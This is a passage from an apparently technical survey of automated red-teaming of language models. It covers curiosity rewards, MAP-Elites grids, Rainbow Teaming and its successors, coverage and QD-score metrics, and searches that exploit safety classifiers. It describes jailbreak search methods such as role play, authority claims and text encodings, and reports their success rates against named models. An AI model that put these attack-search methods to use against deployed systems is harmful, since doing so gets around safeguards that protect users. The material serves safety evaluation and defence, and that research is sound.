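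Averaging a prompt's similarity to all earlier prompts can miss repetition that a comparison with its nearest neighbors would catch. Suppose 990 of 1,000 earlier prompts belong to one family and 10 to another, with a similarity of 1 within a family and 0 between families. An eleventh prompt from the small family has an average similarity of 0.01, so it counts as almost entirely new. Compared with only its five nearest neighbors, it would have no novelty. The penalty for shared word sequences would catch a close copy but not a thorough paraphrase. This example uses an average, although the published formula for meaning adds up the similarities, because the discussion of weights treats each penalty as lying between 0 and 1, which implies an average.

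Hong and colleagues tested the method on small models, now long outdated, with three runs per method. On the first task, the target was a version of GPT-2 that continued the opening words of film reviews. The curious attacker succeeded about as often as one trained without the novelty terms, and its successful prompts were much more varied. Raising the randomness of the ordinary attacker's output also increased variety, but by much less. Hong and colleagues attribute this difference to the curious attacker's record of what it has already tried, which a random attacker does not keep.

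On the second task, the targets were GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B, two models trained to follow instructions. The curious attacker was both more successful and more varied than the ordinary one. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploration helps more on this task because effective prompts are harder to find, but they did not test that explanation separately.

The comparison also included a 2023 method by Casper and colleagues that rewards variety in the target's responses instead of in the prompts. It was similarly successful, but its prompts varied little. In nine examples selected by Hong and colleagues, this attacker asked almost the same question eight times. The ordinary attacker repeated one question seven times out of nine, while the curious attacker wrote nine different prompts.

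Those nine prompts also show the limits of measuring novelty in text. At least five have sexual themes. Hong and colleagues noticed that the attacker sometimes exploited Dolly's tendency to continue an unfinished sentence instead of treating it as an instruction. Prompts on different topics can all exploit that weakness.

The curious attacker found 196 prompts for which the classifier scored Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses as toxic, although the model had produced no toxic responses in Meta's own tests. This is the paper's most striking figure, but also its least secure. The four examples in the main text are harmless questions, on subjects such as careers and college football, and the responses are polite and confused, including a claim that college football is not a real activity. The classifier gave these responses toxicity scores of 51% to 94%. If they are typical, many of the 196 are classifier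 errors, and a reward for unfamiliar prompts may even lead an attacker towards the odd inputs on which a classifier is least reliable.

Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people to try to get toxic responses from the same model. None succeeded in 100 attempts. This is weak evidence of people's ability, because the attacker had far more attempts. If it wrote 40,000 prompts, as in the other instruction-following experiments, its success rate was about 0.5%, and at that rate 100 attempts would all fail 61% of the time.

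Later red-teaming systems have rewarded difference in other ways. AgentVigil (2025) gives a bonus for breaking tasks that had not been broken before. This is closer to using the robot's final position in the maze, because it depends on an attack's outcome and not its wording. In 2026, AgenticRed's diversity search went back to measuring the distance between attacks, and *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* added a diversity term to an attacker's training.

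### Are red-teaming landscapes deceptive?

The maze shows that a score can mislead a search, but finding out whether the judge's score misleads a red-teaming search requires measurements on prompts. A direct test would keep every prompt regardless of its score, trace each success back through its ancestors, and look for steps where the score fell by more than the noise. If a prompt's score is its success rate on 100 questions, a true rate of 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a measured drop to 25% could easily be noise. Researchers would then give a greedy search the same starting prompts and budget. If it found the same failures through steps that only raised the score, the low-scoring ancestors were not necessary.

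Neither GPTFuzzer's experiments nor those of Hong and colleagues made this test, but some of their results bear on it.

Some evidence counts against strong deception in red teaming. In the hard maze, selection by fitness did no better than random selection, but in GPTFuzzer's experiments, reward-guided selection clearly beat random choice. Tava also found that an attack was more likely to succeed if it resembled an earlier success. The score therefore helped find some failures. It could still have led the search away from others, as it does in the five-bit trap, and a high success rate would not reveal those other failures.

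Other evidence shows that low-scoring prompts can have successful descendants. GPTFuzzer found successful templates even when it started only from ones that had failed on every question. This is the most direct of the three results, but it does not establish deception, because the templates started at zero and their descendants could not score lower. The result fits a flat landscape, where many prompts score the same and the score gives no direction. In a flat landscape, a search may only need to keep failed prompts and try more mutations of them, whereas in a deceptive one it must sometimes choose a prompt that scores worse than the alternatives.

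The success of curiosity on instruction-following models could have the same two explanations. Few of the ordinary attacker's prompts drew even mildly toxic responses from GPT2-alpaca. The attacker may have followed the score into a dead end, or it may have received too little reward to learn from. A third possibility is that it settled too early on the few prompts that worked. Novelty rewards would help in all three cases, so we can't tell from their success which one occurred.

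In experiments on coding agents, an agent's own score only weakly predicted how well its best descendant would do, which makes deception in prompt search more plausible. But this evidence is only an analogy, because a coding agent rewrites its own program and a prompt does not. So far, the measured results support keeping failed prompts as possible parents more strongly than they support ignoring the judge's score.

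## Rainbow Teaming: keeping the best attack in each cell of a grid

A search that keeps failed prompts as possible parents needs a rule for choosing which ones to keep. MAP-Elites keeps a low-scoring candidate as long as it is the best of its kind so far. It is a widely used form of quality-diversity search, which looks for many good solutions that differ from one another. Rainbow Teaming applied MAP-Elites to language models in 2024, and several later red-teaming systems build on it.

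### How MAP-Elites works

In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) describe a search method in which the user chooses a measure of performance and a few features in which solutions should differ. A robot designer might choose speed as the measure, and height and weight as the features. A candidate's values on these features are its descriptor. The program divides each feature into ranges or categories to form a grid. Each cell stores at most one candidate, called its elite, and the elites together form the archive.

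1. **Start.** The program creates some random candidates, evaluates them and puts each in the cell that matches its descriptor.
2. **Choose a parent.** It picks an occupied cell at random and takes the elite. A low-scoring elite is as likely to breed as a high-scoring one.
3. **Mutate.** It makes a changed copy of the parent.
4. **Evaluate.** It measures the child's performance and descriptor.
5. **Replace within the cell.** If the child's cell is empty, the child goes in. Otherwise the program keeps whichever of the two performs better and discards the other.

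Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out. A child can land in a different cell from its parent, so one kind of solution can lead to another.

If the descriptor in the five-bit trap is the number of ones, the grid has six cells. The string 11110 scores 0, but it stays in the grid because it competes only with other strings that have four ones. If MAP-Elites starts at 00000 and flips one random bit at a time, it finds 11111 after about 44 children on average, whereas the hill climber never leaves 00000. Random guessing takes only 32 tries on average on a problem this small. On a single 20-bit trap, MAP-Elites averages about 1,100 children and guessing averages about a million tries.

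This success depends on the descriptor. If the descriptor were only the first bit, the two cells would soon hold 00000 and 10000, and no single flip could improve either.

Mouret and Clune also warn that some cells may stay empty, either because no possible candidate belongs there or because the search has failed to find one. An empty cell in a red-teaming grid is therefore not evidence that the target is safe against that kind of attack, although theory gives some guidance on how long a grid should take to fill.

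### Coverage and QD-score

Archive coverage is the number of filled cells divided by the total number of cells. The QD-score is the sum of the elites' scores, which Cully and Demiris (2017) call the total quality in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*. The QD-score rises when the search fills a new cell or improves the elite in a filled one.

Here is an invented archive with three risk categories and three attack styles, scored by a judge from 0 to 1:

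| | Style 1 | Style 2 | Style 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.9 | 0.4 | empty |
| Risk B | 0.7 | empty | 0.2 |
| Risk C | 0.8 | 0.1 | empty |

Six of the nine cells are full, so coverage is 67%. The QD-score is 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 3.1, out of a possible 9.

Suppose the elite in the top left cell now has three children. The first scores 0.5 and belongs in the cell for risk B and style 3, where it replaces the prompt that scored 0.2. The second scores 0.85 but belongs in its parent's cell, so the program discards it, even though it would have been the second-best prompt in the archive. The third scores only 0.05 but goes into the empty cell for risk C and style 3. Coverage is now 78% and the QD-score is 3.45.

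Neither figure measures how many attacks worked. If a score of 0.5 or more counts as a success, only four of the nine cells contain a successful attack. An archive with seven prompts that each scored about 0.49 would have the same coverage and QD-score but no successful attacks.

### The curiosity score: credit from child to parent

Picking parents at random becomes inefficient in a large archive, because most of the attempts may go to elites whose children never enter it. Cully and Demiris therefore give each candidate a curiosity score, which starts at 0, rises by 1 whenever one of its children enters the archive, and falls by 0.5 whenever one doesn't. The program picks parents with high scores more often. In the example above, the parent has two children that enter and one that doesn't, so its score is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. A parent's score shows no net change if one in three of its children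 enters.

This is inherited credit over only one generation, from child to parent. GPTFuzzer's UCB rule also credits only the parent, but it rewards any successful child, including a near-copy of an earlier success. Under the curiosity score, a child that is no better than its cell's elite lowers its parent's score. As nearby cells fill with good solutions, fewer children enter the grid, the parent's score falls and the search moves elsewhere, which limits how long one family can dominate.

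The protection is weaker when scores are noisy. A near-copy of an elite has roughly an even chance of beating it the first time, which is enough for the parent to gain credit on average. A small real improvement within a cell also earns as much credit as filling a new cell.

Cully and Demiris tested the curiosity score on two simulated robots. The first was an eight-jointed arm that had to find ways to reach every point around it. With a grid of 10,000 cells, the score made a negligible difference compared with choosing parents at random. With an archive that separated solutions by distance instead of a grid, it gave a small but statistically significant improvement. The second robot had six legs and had to learn to walk in every direction. On this task, the curiosity score gave significantly better results than the other methods with both kinds of archive. The arm searches had five times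 as many evaluations, which may have given random selection enough time to catch up.

The score worked poorly on the arm task when the program chose parents only from a population of 200 recent candidates instead of the whole archive of about 6,000. Cully and Demiris think the candidates with the highest scores were probably no longer in the population.

Rainbow Teaming and the four successors described below do not use the curiosity score. Adding it would take no extra queries, because the program already determines whether each child enters the archive.

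### Rainbow Teaming's loop

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used a grid of ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, by ten attack styles, such as role play. A version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters both mutated the prompts and judged the responses. It also wrote the first prompts, so the search needed no existing collection of attacks. Each step then works as follows:

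1. **Choose a parent.** The program picks a prompt from the archive at random.
2. **Choose a destination.** It picks the cell that the child should fill, strongly favoring cells with low scores. At the published setting, a cell that scores 0.2 is about 1,100 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.9.
3. **Mutate twice.** The language model rewrites the prompt to fit the destination's risk category, then rewrites the result to fit its attack style.
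4. **Filter.** The program discards the child if its wording is too similar to its parent's. This removes about 24% of children.
5. **Compare.** The target responds to the child, and the judge decides whether this response is more harmful than the response to the destination's current prompt. The judge compares the pair several times, with the order swapped, and the majority decides. If the child wins, it replaces the current prompt.

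Step 2 uses scores from Llama Guard, a safety classifier, but step 5 uses only the judge's comparisons. Samvelyan and colleagues chose comparisons because language models agree with people more often when comparing two responses than when scoring one, and because a numerical score can reach its maximum, leaving no way to identify a better prompt. When they tried Llama Guard's score in step 5, attack success rose as measured by Llama Guard but fell as measured by GPT-4, because the search had exploited the classifier.

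Standard MAP-Elites measures each child to find out which cell it belongs in. Rainbow Teaming picks the cell first and tells the language model to write a prompt that fits it. This directs effort to weak cells and avoids errors in sorting prompts, but if the model doesn't follow the instruction, the program stores the prompt under the wrong label. Because any prompt can fill an empty cell, the archive reaches 100% coverage once the program has tried every cell, no matter how safe the target is.

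### What the success rates count

After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These figures are averages of three runs per model. All four targets were released in 2023 or 2024 and are long out of date.

The rates describe the 100 prompts left at the end, not all the attempts. The program handled prompts in batches of 16 to 64, so 2,000 iterations produced between 32,000 and 128,000 candidates before filtering. A rate of 92% means that the search found a working attack for 92 of the 100 cells.

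Samvelyan and colleagues compared the full method with two reduced versions. One wrote each prompt from scratch instead of starting from a parent, and the other mutated prompts only within their own cells. Both succeeded less often against Llama 2-chat 7B. Their loops were similar enough to the full method's that each iteration should have used about as much compute, though the paper does not report matching the number of queries. A separate experiment searched for trivia questions that the target would answer wrongly. Building on earlier questions filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% when each question was written from scratch, and raised the average score from 0.79 to 0.91. These results support keeping an archive of parents, but neither experiment tested whether parents should get credit for their children.

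The comparison with PAIR, an outside method from 2023, is less even. PAIR uses a language model to revise an attack repeatedly for one harmful request. On 100 requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, PAIR generated 2,000 prompts in total, using the same language model as Rainbow Teaming. Rainbow Teaming's archive held 1,000 prompts, and the target answered each prompt four times.

| Measure | PAIR | Rainbow Teaming |
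|---|---|---|
| Requests with a success, JailbreakBench's classifier | 1 | 7 |
| Requests with a success, Llama Guard | 11 | 41 |
| Word overlap among prompts (self-BLEU, lower is more varied) | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Rainbow Teaming's 1,000 prompts were selected through a longer search that generated candidates in batches of 64. If it ran for the usual 2,000 iterations, it generated up to 128,000 candidates, 64 times as many as PAIR. The comparison therefore does not show which method finds more failures from the same number of candidates. The result also depends greatly on the judge, since Llama Guard labeled 66 of Rainbow Teaming's prompts as successes and JailbreakBench's classifier only 8.

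### A full grid of near-copies

Storing one prompt per cell does not guarantee that the prompts differ. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search with and without the similarity filter:

| Measure | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 99% |
| Word overlap among prompts (self-BLEU) | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Compression ratio of the archive | 3.10 | 6.35 |

A higher compression ratio means more repetition. Without the filter, the search reused highly effective prompts in many cells, with small changes. The grid did not prevent this because a single prompt can plausibly fit several categories. The more repetitive archive would have looked better if judged only on coverage and success.

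The filter is a partial remedy because it compares each child prompt only with its parent. Two children of the same parent can still be nearly identical, and a prompt can closely resemble its grandparent.

### Fine-tuning on the discovered prompts

Samvelyan and colleagues next used the attacks to make a model safer. They collected 1,500 prompts from 15 archives, had a larger model write safe refusals to 1,200 of them, and trained Llama 2-chat 7B on these examples. The success rate of the other 300 prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%, as judged by GPT-4. The model's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point.

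They then ran Rainbow Teaming again on the fine-tuned model, and after 2,000 iterations, 39% of the attacks in the new archive worked. This search could adapt to the model's defenses, whereas the 300 test prompts came from the same grid and mutating model as the training prompts and probably resembled them. Training made the model much harder to attack, but it removed far fewer weaknesses than the 0.3% success rate on the test prompts suggests.

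### Ruby Teaming: remembering earlier attacks

In Rainbow Teaming, the mutating model receives a parent prompt and a description of the destination cell, but no record of what the search has already tried there. *Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) adds a memory to each cell, which holds the three prompts most recently accepted there, each with a critique written by a language model. The mutating model uses this memory when it rewrites a prompt for the cell's attack style.

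The target was again Llama 2-chat 7B, and the grid had 11 risk categories and 10 attack styles. After 3,000 iterations, 74% of the attacks in Ruby Teaming's archive succeeded, compared with 54% for Rainbow Teaming. Ruby Teaming's successes were also spread more evenly across the risk categories, with an evenness index of 0.95 versus 0.89. This index does not measure how much the prompts differ, so an archive of nearly identical prompts could get a perfect score.

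Two categories account for about 60% of the overall gain. Success rose from 0% to 70% for specialized advice, such as medical or legal, and from 30% to 90% for privacy. It did not change in five of the other nine categories. Keeping four prompts in memory instead of three lowered success after 1,000 iterations from 65% to 49%. Such a surprisingly large drop from a small change suggests that results may vary a lot between runs.

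Toh and colleagues could not reproduce Rainbow Teaming's original results. They attribute this mainly to using a mutating model with 7 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. The memory clearly helped their version of the search, but it may help less with a more capable mutating model.

### Ferret: several candidates at each step

Rainbow Teaming tests one child of each chosen parent, and that child may be a poor one. *Ferret*, by Pala, Toh and colleagues, generates several children, discards those that do not match the intended risk category, and uses a scoring function to choose the best of the rest. They tried several scoring functions, including Llama Guard 2 and a reward model they trained to rank prompts by harmfulness.

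The table shows success rates against two older models after searches of up to 2,000 iterations. The second row is Rainbow Teaming with only the category filter added.

| Version | Llama 2, Llama Guard 2 | Llama 2, GPT-4 | Llama 3, Llama Guard 2 | Llama 3, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 49% | 92% | 60% | 90% |
| With category filter | 89% | 81% | 92% | 80% |
| Ferret with reward model | 95% | 95% | 94% | 89% |
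| Ferret with Llama Guard 2 | 100% | 78% | 100% | 76% |

Pala and colleagues emphasize that Ferret beats Rainbow Teaming by 46 and 34 points when Llama Guard 2 is the judge, but the category filter alone accounts for 40 and 32 of those points. When GPT-4 is the judge, Ferret with the reward model is only 3 points ahead on Llama 2 and 1 point behind on Llama 3.

One explanation for both judges' results is that many of the original prompts may have produced harmful responses in the wrong category, which a general judge would count and a category-specific one would not. In that case, the filter kept prompts in the right category but made them less harmful overall, and choosing among several candidates recovered most of that loss. If so, Rainbow Teaming's labels were often wrong when a small model did the mutating, and its grid was misleading about which risks it had covered.

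The last row is another example of the classifier exploitation described earlier. When Llama Guard 2 both guided the search and measured the results, the success rate was 100%, but GPT-4's labels differed for roughly a quarter of the prompts.

### RainbowPlus: many prompts per cell

A grid that keeps only the best attack in each of its 100 cells can return at most 100 prompts, and it discards good attacks that share a cell with a slightly better one. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) instead stores every prompt that scores above 0.6. Each iteration makes 20 mutations of one parent, removes those that are too similar in wording, and scores the rest independently.

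Against Ministral-8B, a 2024 model, RainbowPlus collected an average of 10,418 prompts in 1,000 iterations, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. Both methods had a diversity score of 0.84, but Dang and colleagues calculated RainbowPlus's score from only the best prompt in each cell, because comparing all the prompts would have taken too much computation. The score therefore doesn't cover the other 10,000 or so prompts, which could be variations on a few attacks.

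RainbowPlus's headline success rate of 95.55%, compared with 54.36% for Rainbow Teaming, also counts only the best prompt in each cell. Across its whole archive, the rate was 87.39%. RainbowPlus can generate up to 20,000 candidates in 1,000 iterations. Dang and colleagues do not say that Rainbow Teaming had the same number, so more attempts may explain some of the gap.

The threshold also removes a useful feature of MAP-Elites. A prompt that scores 0.3 would stay in a standard archive if its cell had nothing better, but RainbowPlus discards it.

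On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, RainbowPlus succeeded on an average of 81.1% of requests across 12 older models. It averaged about 94% on the ten small open models, but 29% on GPT-4o Mini and 6% on GPT-4.1 Nano, the two commercial models in the test. Another automated method, AutoDAN-Turbo, reached 20.5% on GPT-4.1 Nano. High success on small open models is evidently a poor predictor of success on better-defended ones.

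### Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming: specialized attackers

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) trains models to write attacks instead of evolving individual prompts. Its system, QDRT, uses four small attacker models and a grid of 14 risk categories by 11 attack styles, or 154 cells. Each attacker specializes in some of the styles. Every 400 training steps, the program reassigns the styles, giving each attacker those it already tends to produce.

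During training, the program gives an attacker a target category and style. The reward is the product of three numbers: how harmful the response is, how likely the response is to belong to the target category, and how likely the prompt is to have the target style. If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the reward is 0.36. A harmful prompt of the wrong kind gets a low reward. The program also stores attacks in the archive under the judges' labels, not the target ones, which avoids the labeling problem in Rainbow Teaming.

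The main comparison includes GFlowNets, which train an attacker to produce prompts in proportion to their reward instead of concentrating on the best one. The targets are open models from 2024, and each pair of figures shows coverage and QD-score.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40%, 32.1 | 66%, 53.2 | 46%, 60.0 |
| Ruby Teaming | 58%, 45.5 | 82%, 74.8 | 54%, 64.6 |
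| GFlowNets | 74%, 80.2 | 75%, 77.0 | 80%, 101.3 |
| QDRT | 96%, 102.2 | 98%, 93.9 | 98%, 130.2 |

Rainbow Teaming's coverage is far below 100% here because judges, not instructions, decide which cell each prompt belongs in.

Dividing the QD-score by the number of filled cells gives the average score of an elite. Against Llama-3.1-8B, this average is about 0.69 for QDRT and 0.70 for GFlowNets, and the two are also close on the other targets. QDRT's advantage over GFlowNets therefore comes mostly from filling more cells rather than from finding stronger attacks.

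Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming started from raw benchmark prompts, while the trained attackers first learned from prompts that PAIR had improved. One attacker that learned only to imitate these improved prompts for a requested cell, with no reinforcement learning, covered 75–83% of the grid, more than Rainbow Teaming covered on any target. The comparison between QDRT and GFlowNets is fairer because both had the same evaluations and training steps.

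The number of specialized attackers seems to matter less. On Gemma-2-9B, coverage was 96% with two and 98% with eight, while the QD-score rose from 91.3 to 99.6.

In a 2026 update of the paper, Wang and colleagues relabeled the attack styles with a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. QDRT's scores fell by 2–10% but were still higher than those of GFlowNets on all three targets. They also tested the prompts written for Gemma-2-9B on models not used in the search, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat, and QDRT's prompts transferred best. GPT-5-Chat is the most recent target in the experiments described here, and OpenAI has since replaced it.

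Other work from 2026 applies the grid in new settings. *T-MAP* (2026) uses risk categories and attack styles to search for prompts that make AI agents take harmful sequences of actions with their tools. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) evolves attack strategies instead of prompt text, and labels each cell of its archive by strategy and encoding.

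### Failures outside the list

The main objection to all these systems is that people wrote the categories before the search began. Rainbow Teaming never targets a kind of failure missing from its list. Standard MAP-Elites might find one by accident, but would put it in the nearest available cell and discard it if the current elite scored higher. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that fixed categories are a limitation, and Dang and colleagues say the same of RainbowPlus.

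A fixed list can still direct a search towards a neglected topic if someone has thought to include that topic. In Toh and colleagues' experiment, Rainbow Teaming had no success with specialized advice, and the grid made this gap obvious. A similar gap in STAR became apparent only through comparison with conversations that users had flagged.

One reply to the objection is to let the search expand its own list. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that continually finds new attack methods and adds them to its collection. The paper's comparison table marks Rainbow Teaming as unable to add new attacks. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) has the mutating model write from the viewpoint of different people, both experts and ordinary users, and generates some of these personas during the search. Both approaches widen the range of attacks, but neither necessarily extends the list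 of failures, because a new attack may only expose a familiar failure.

Another reply is to replace the categories with a learned measure of similarity, such as the distance between numerical representations of the prompts. QDRT's experiments partially test this idea by including GFlowNets, which encouraged this kind of variety. GFlowNets covered 74–80% of the grid, compared with 96–98% for QDRT, so varied text did not lead to all the categories of interest. However, QDRT had an advantage because it trained on the same categories that the researchers used to measure coverage. GFlowNets may also have found kinds of failure that the grid did not include. Wang and colleagues leave tests with other sets of categories to future work.

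A language model could also decide whether each candidate is new. *QD-Rec* (2026) does this for recommendations, not red teaming. Its archive kept growing throughout the search, but the average distance between entries changed little after about the first 100 evaluations. The paper suggests that later entries were probably distinct ideas within a region the archive already spanned. Those entries could still be useful, because they can fill real gaps without increasing the average distance. But a growing archive alone doesn't show that a search is reaching new regions.

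An archive without a grid still requires a choice of features. Cully and Demiris's gridless archive produced collections similar to those from the grid, but it needed a descriptor to measure the distance between solutions. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) forms groups without a grid by comparing the text of the prompts, so prompts that exploit the same weakness can again count as different because their wording differs.

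The evidence so far therefore supports expanding descriptors to find more varied attacks, but not yet to find failures that nobody had listed. Researchers could test whether it finds unlisted failures by leaving a known risk category out of the starting list and seeing whether the search rediscovers it. The judge would need to detect harm outside the listed categories, or it would score those discoveries as safe and the search would discard them.

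## A 216-cell grid on four models: flat scores and empty cells

Reports on grid searches usually state how much of the grid was filled. Subhadip Mitra's *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, a small study run in January 2026, is a useful case for examining whether that figure shows how thoroughly a model was tested, because its grid is simple enough to check by hand.

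Each candidate combines a main strategy (such as role play or a claim of authority), a secondary strategy and one of six text encodings, which the program turns into a prompt. The grid has 216 cells, one for each combination of six main strategies, six encodings and six ranges of prompt length. The search ran against GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for 30 generations of 30 candidates, or about 900 prompts per model, and against Devstral-small-2 for 20 generations, or about 600 prompts. Newer models have replaced all four.

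The judge checks each response for refusal phrases and scores a refusal 0, compliance 1 and anything ambiguous 0.4. The best score was 1.0 against Devstral, 0.8 against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, and 0.4 against Claude. The published scale has no 0.8, so the scoring description must be incomplete.

### What 16.7% is a percentage of

After 30 generations, 36 of the 216 cells (16.7%) were filled, and the number had stopped rising by about generation 20. The study describes this as a sign that the search had converged within its budget. But if each prompt had been equally likely to land in any cell, the 600 prompts of the first 20 generations would have filled about 203 cells. Either most of the empty cells were hard or impossible to reach, or the program left refused prompts out of the archive.

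Prompt length probably made many cells hard to reach. All the attacks carried the same placeholder request, so a prompt's length depended mostly on its strategy and encoding. There are exactly 36 pairs of strategy and encoding, so perhaps each pair always produced prompts of similar length and filled one cell.

The published shares don't fit this guess. If each pair filled one cell, each strategy would hold six of the 36 cells, or 17%. Hypothetical framing held 31% and authority claims only 9%. In an archive of 36 cells, 31% is about 11 cells, but there are only six encodings, so at least five of those cells must repeat a pair at another length. Authority claims held about three cells, so about three of their six pairs must be missing. The other four strategies held 28%, 14%, 10% and 8%. Counting at most six pairs per strategy, the archive held at most about 27 different pairs. The shares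 pool all four models, so 27 is an average per model. The match between 36 cells and 36 pairs therefore looks like a coincidence.

The study reports at least 10 distinct pairs per model, which gives a range for the second row below.

| What defines a cell | Cells | Filled | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy, encoding and length | 216 | 36 | 16.7% |
| Strategy and encoding | 36 | 10–27 | 28–75% |
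| Strategy | 6 | 6 | 100% |

All three rows describe the same prompts. Rotalabs, the lab where Mitra works, publishes a software package for this kind of search. The package's example grid replaces the six length ranges with two categories, prompts that use a persona and prompts that don't. That grid has 72 cells, so 36 full cells would count as 50% coverage.

According to the study's poster, the empty cells are either unexplored or consistently refused. Repeated refusals would be some evidence that the target resists that kind of attack, and publishing the number of attempts per cell would show where they occurred. But under the usual MAP-Elites rule, even a refused prompt fills an empty cell, so a filled cell shows only that the search produced a prompt of that kind.

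### Claude's flat scores

Every response from Claude scored 0.4. In MAP-Elites, a new prompt replaces a cell's elite only by scoring higher, so each cell kept its first prompt and the search moved at random. Inherited credit would not have helped, because every ancestor's average would also have been 0.4. A novelty reward would at least have directed the search towards untried combinations.

This landscape is flat, meaning that the scores give the search no direction. In a deceptive landscape, they would steer it the wrong way. Robustness is a property of the target model, and means that it rarely fails however good the search is. A robust model often gives flat scores, but a vulnerable model can too if the judge is coarse. Suppose three successive prompts draw responses containing 5%, 20% and 35% of the harmful information requested. None is a plain refusal or full compliance, so a coarse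 judge might score all three 0.4, and the search would not favor the third prompt when breeding new ones. A finer judge would score each response higher than the last, so the search could build on the third.

The workshop abstract of *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* describes Claude's result as "robust refusal", although a refusal should have scored 0. The poster calls the responses ambiguous and interprets them as soft refusals, which acknowledge a request and then redirect the conversation. That may be right, but Claude had only a placeholder to respond to, so it may have had nothing definite to refuse. Rescoring the stored responses with a finer-grained judge would help settle this without new queries to Claude.

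A manual check of 50 responses found that the judge had misclassified six, or about 12%. With a sample this small, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 24%. None of the errors was a false positive, so the judge is more likely to have missed successes than to have counted failures as successes. This is another reason not to read Claude's 0.4 as proof of robustness.

Other systems give the search more feedback. *T-MAP*, which attacks agents that use tools, grades outcomes on four levels: refusal, failed tool calls, partial success and a completed harmful action. When two prompts reach the same level, a judge compares what the agent did for each and keeps the prompt that came closer to completing the harmful action.

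### A ceiling at 0.50

A scoring formula can also flatten the scores across a grid, which may have happened in a larger study. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) used a 625-cell grid whose axes measured how indirect a prompt is and how much authority it claims. Against GPT-5-Mini, a model from 2025, no score exceeded 0.50 and the average was 0.47. They interpret this as strong robustness with a hard ceiling.

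Two judges each gave a safe-or-unsafe vote and a confidence score, and the published settings weight votes and probabilities equally. If the final score is half vote and half probability, a response that both judges vote safe cannot score above 0.50. If the probability is also a judge's confidence in its own verdict, a response that both judges vote safe with high confidence would score nearly 0.50.

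One attack method also peaked at exactly 0.50 against GPT-OSS-20B, although three others reached 1.00, and this too suggests that the ceiling comes from the formula. GPT-5-Mini may well be robust, since none of the methods tried on it got a response past the threshold of 0.50. But its average of 0.47 doesn't show how close any attack came.

### Full cells and confirmed failures

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, separate three kinds of coverage: the share of cells that the search visited, the share in which it found a verified failure, and the share in which a repair has a proven limit on how bad any remaining failure can be. The results from Munshi and colleagues show how far apart the first two can be:

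| Target | Full cells | Cells scoring above 0.5 | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 (63%) | 370 | 366.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 (36%) | 146 | 165.8 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 (72%) | 0 | 213.2 |

The model with the highest coverage had no failures, but its QD-score was higher than that of a model with 146 failing cells.

Counting only the failing cells is better, but the count depends on what qualifies as a failure. Shihab and Afrin tested process reward models, which score each step in the solution to a math problem. They looked for edits that made a correct solution wrong but raised its score. On one model, they found such edits in all 25 cells of their grid, but the largest rise in score was 0.005. On another, they found them in only 10 cells, but the largest rise was 0.294. The first model looks worse by coverage, even though it is far less exploitable in practice.

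Several failing cells can also share one underlying failure. Against agents built on GPT-5-Mini, *T-MAP* completed harmful actions in an average of 58% of its 64 cells, or about 37. Together, these successes used an average of about 22 distinct tool sequences.

Repairing nearly every cell can still leave a severe failure. Shihab and Afrin simulated a grid of 576 cells with known severities and repaired each cell that the search reached. With 96% of the cells repaired, the worst remaining failure was still 62% as severe as the worst original one. They also prove that the repaired fraction alone cannot guarantee a lower worst case, because an unrepaired cell may be the worst one. A guarantee requires a limit r on the distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one, and a limit L on how much severity can change per unit of distance. If tested attacks have a severity of at most ε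 after repair, the worst case is then at most ε + Lr. For prompts in ordinary language, nobody has an obvious way to establish r or L.

### Would a simpler search have done as well?

The 216-cell study had no baseline with the same budget. Its 900 prompts per model were enough to try each of the 36 pairs 25 times, so simple enumeration might have found the same weaknesses.

Shihab and Afrin compared the methods at 45 evaluations per solution each. Random edits and exhaustive enumeration both found failures in 48% of the 25 cells, compared with 40% for MAP-Elites and 12% for a search for the single worst edit. Trying everything takes little compute on a grid this small, so an evolutionary search has little room to help.

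Evolution did much better than random sampling on the 625-cell grid. With 15,000 queries each against Llama-3-8B, random prompts filled 5% of the cells and MAP-Elites filled 63%. But PAIR, which keeps no grid, filled 61%. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled more cells than MAP-Elites (63% against 36%) but found half as many failing cells (73 against 146). One row of this comparison must contain an error, because it lists 173 failing cells for a method that filled only 45 cells (7% of the grid).

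### Do the maps repeat?

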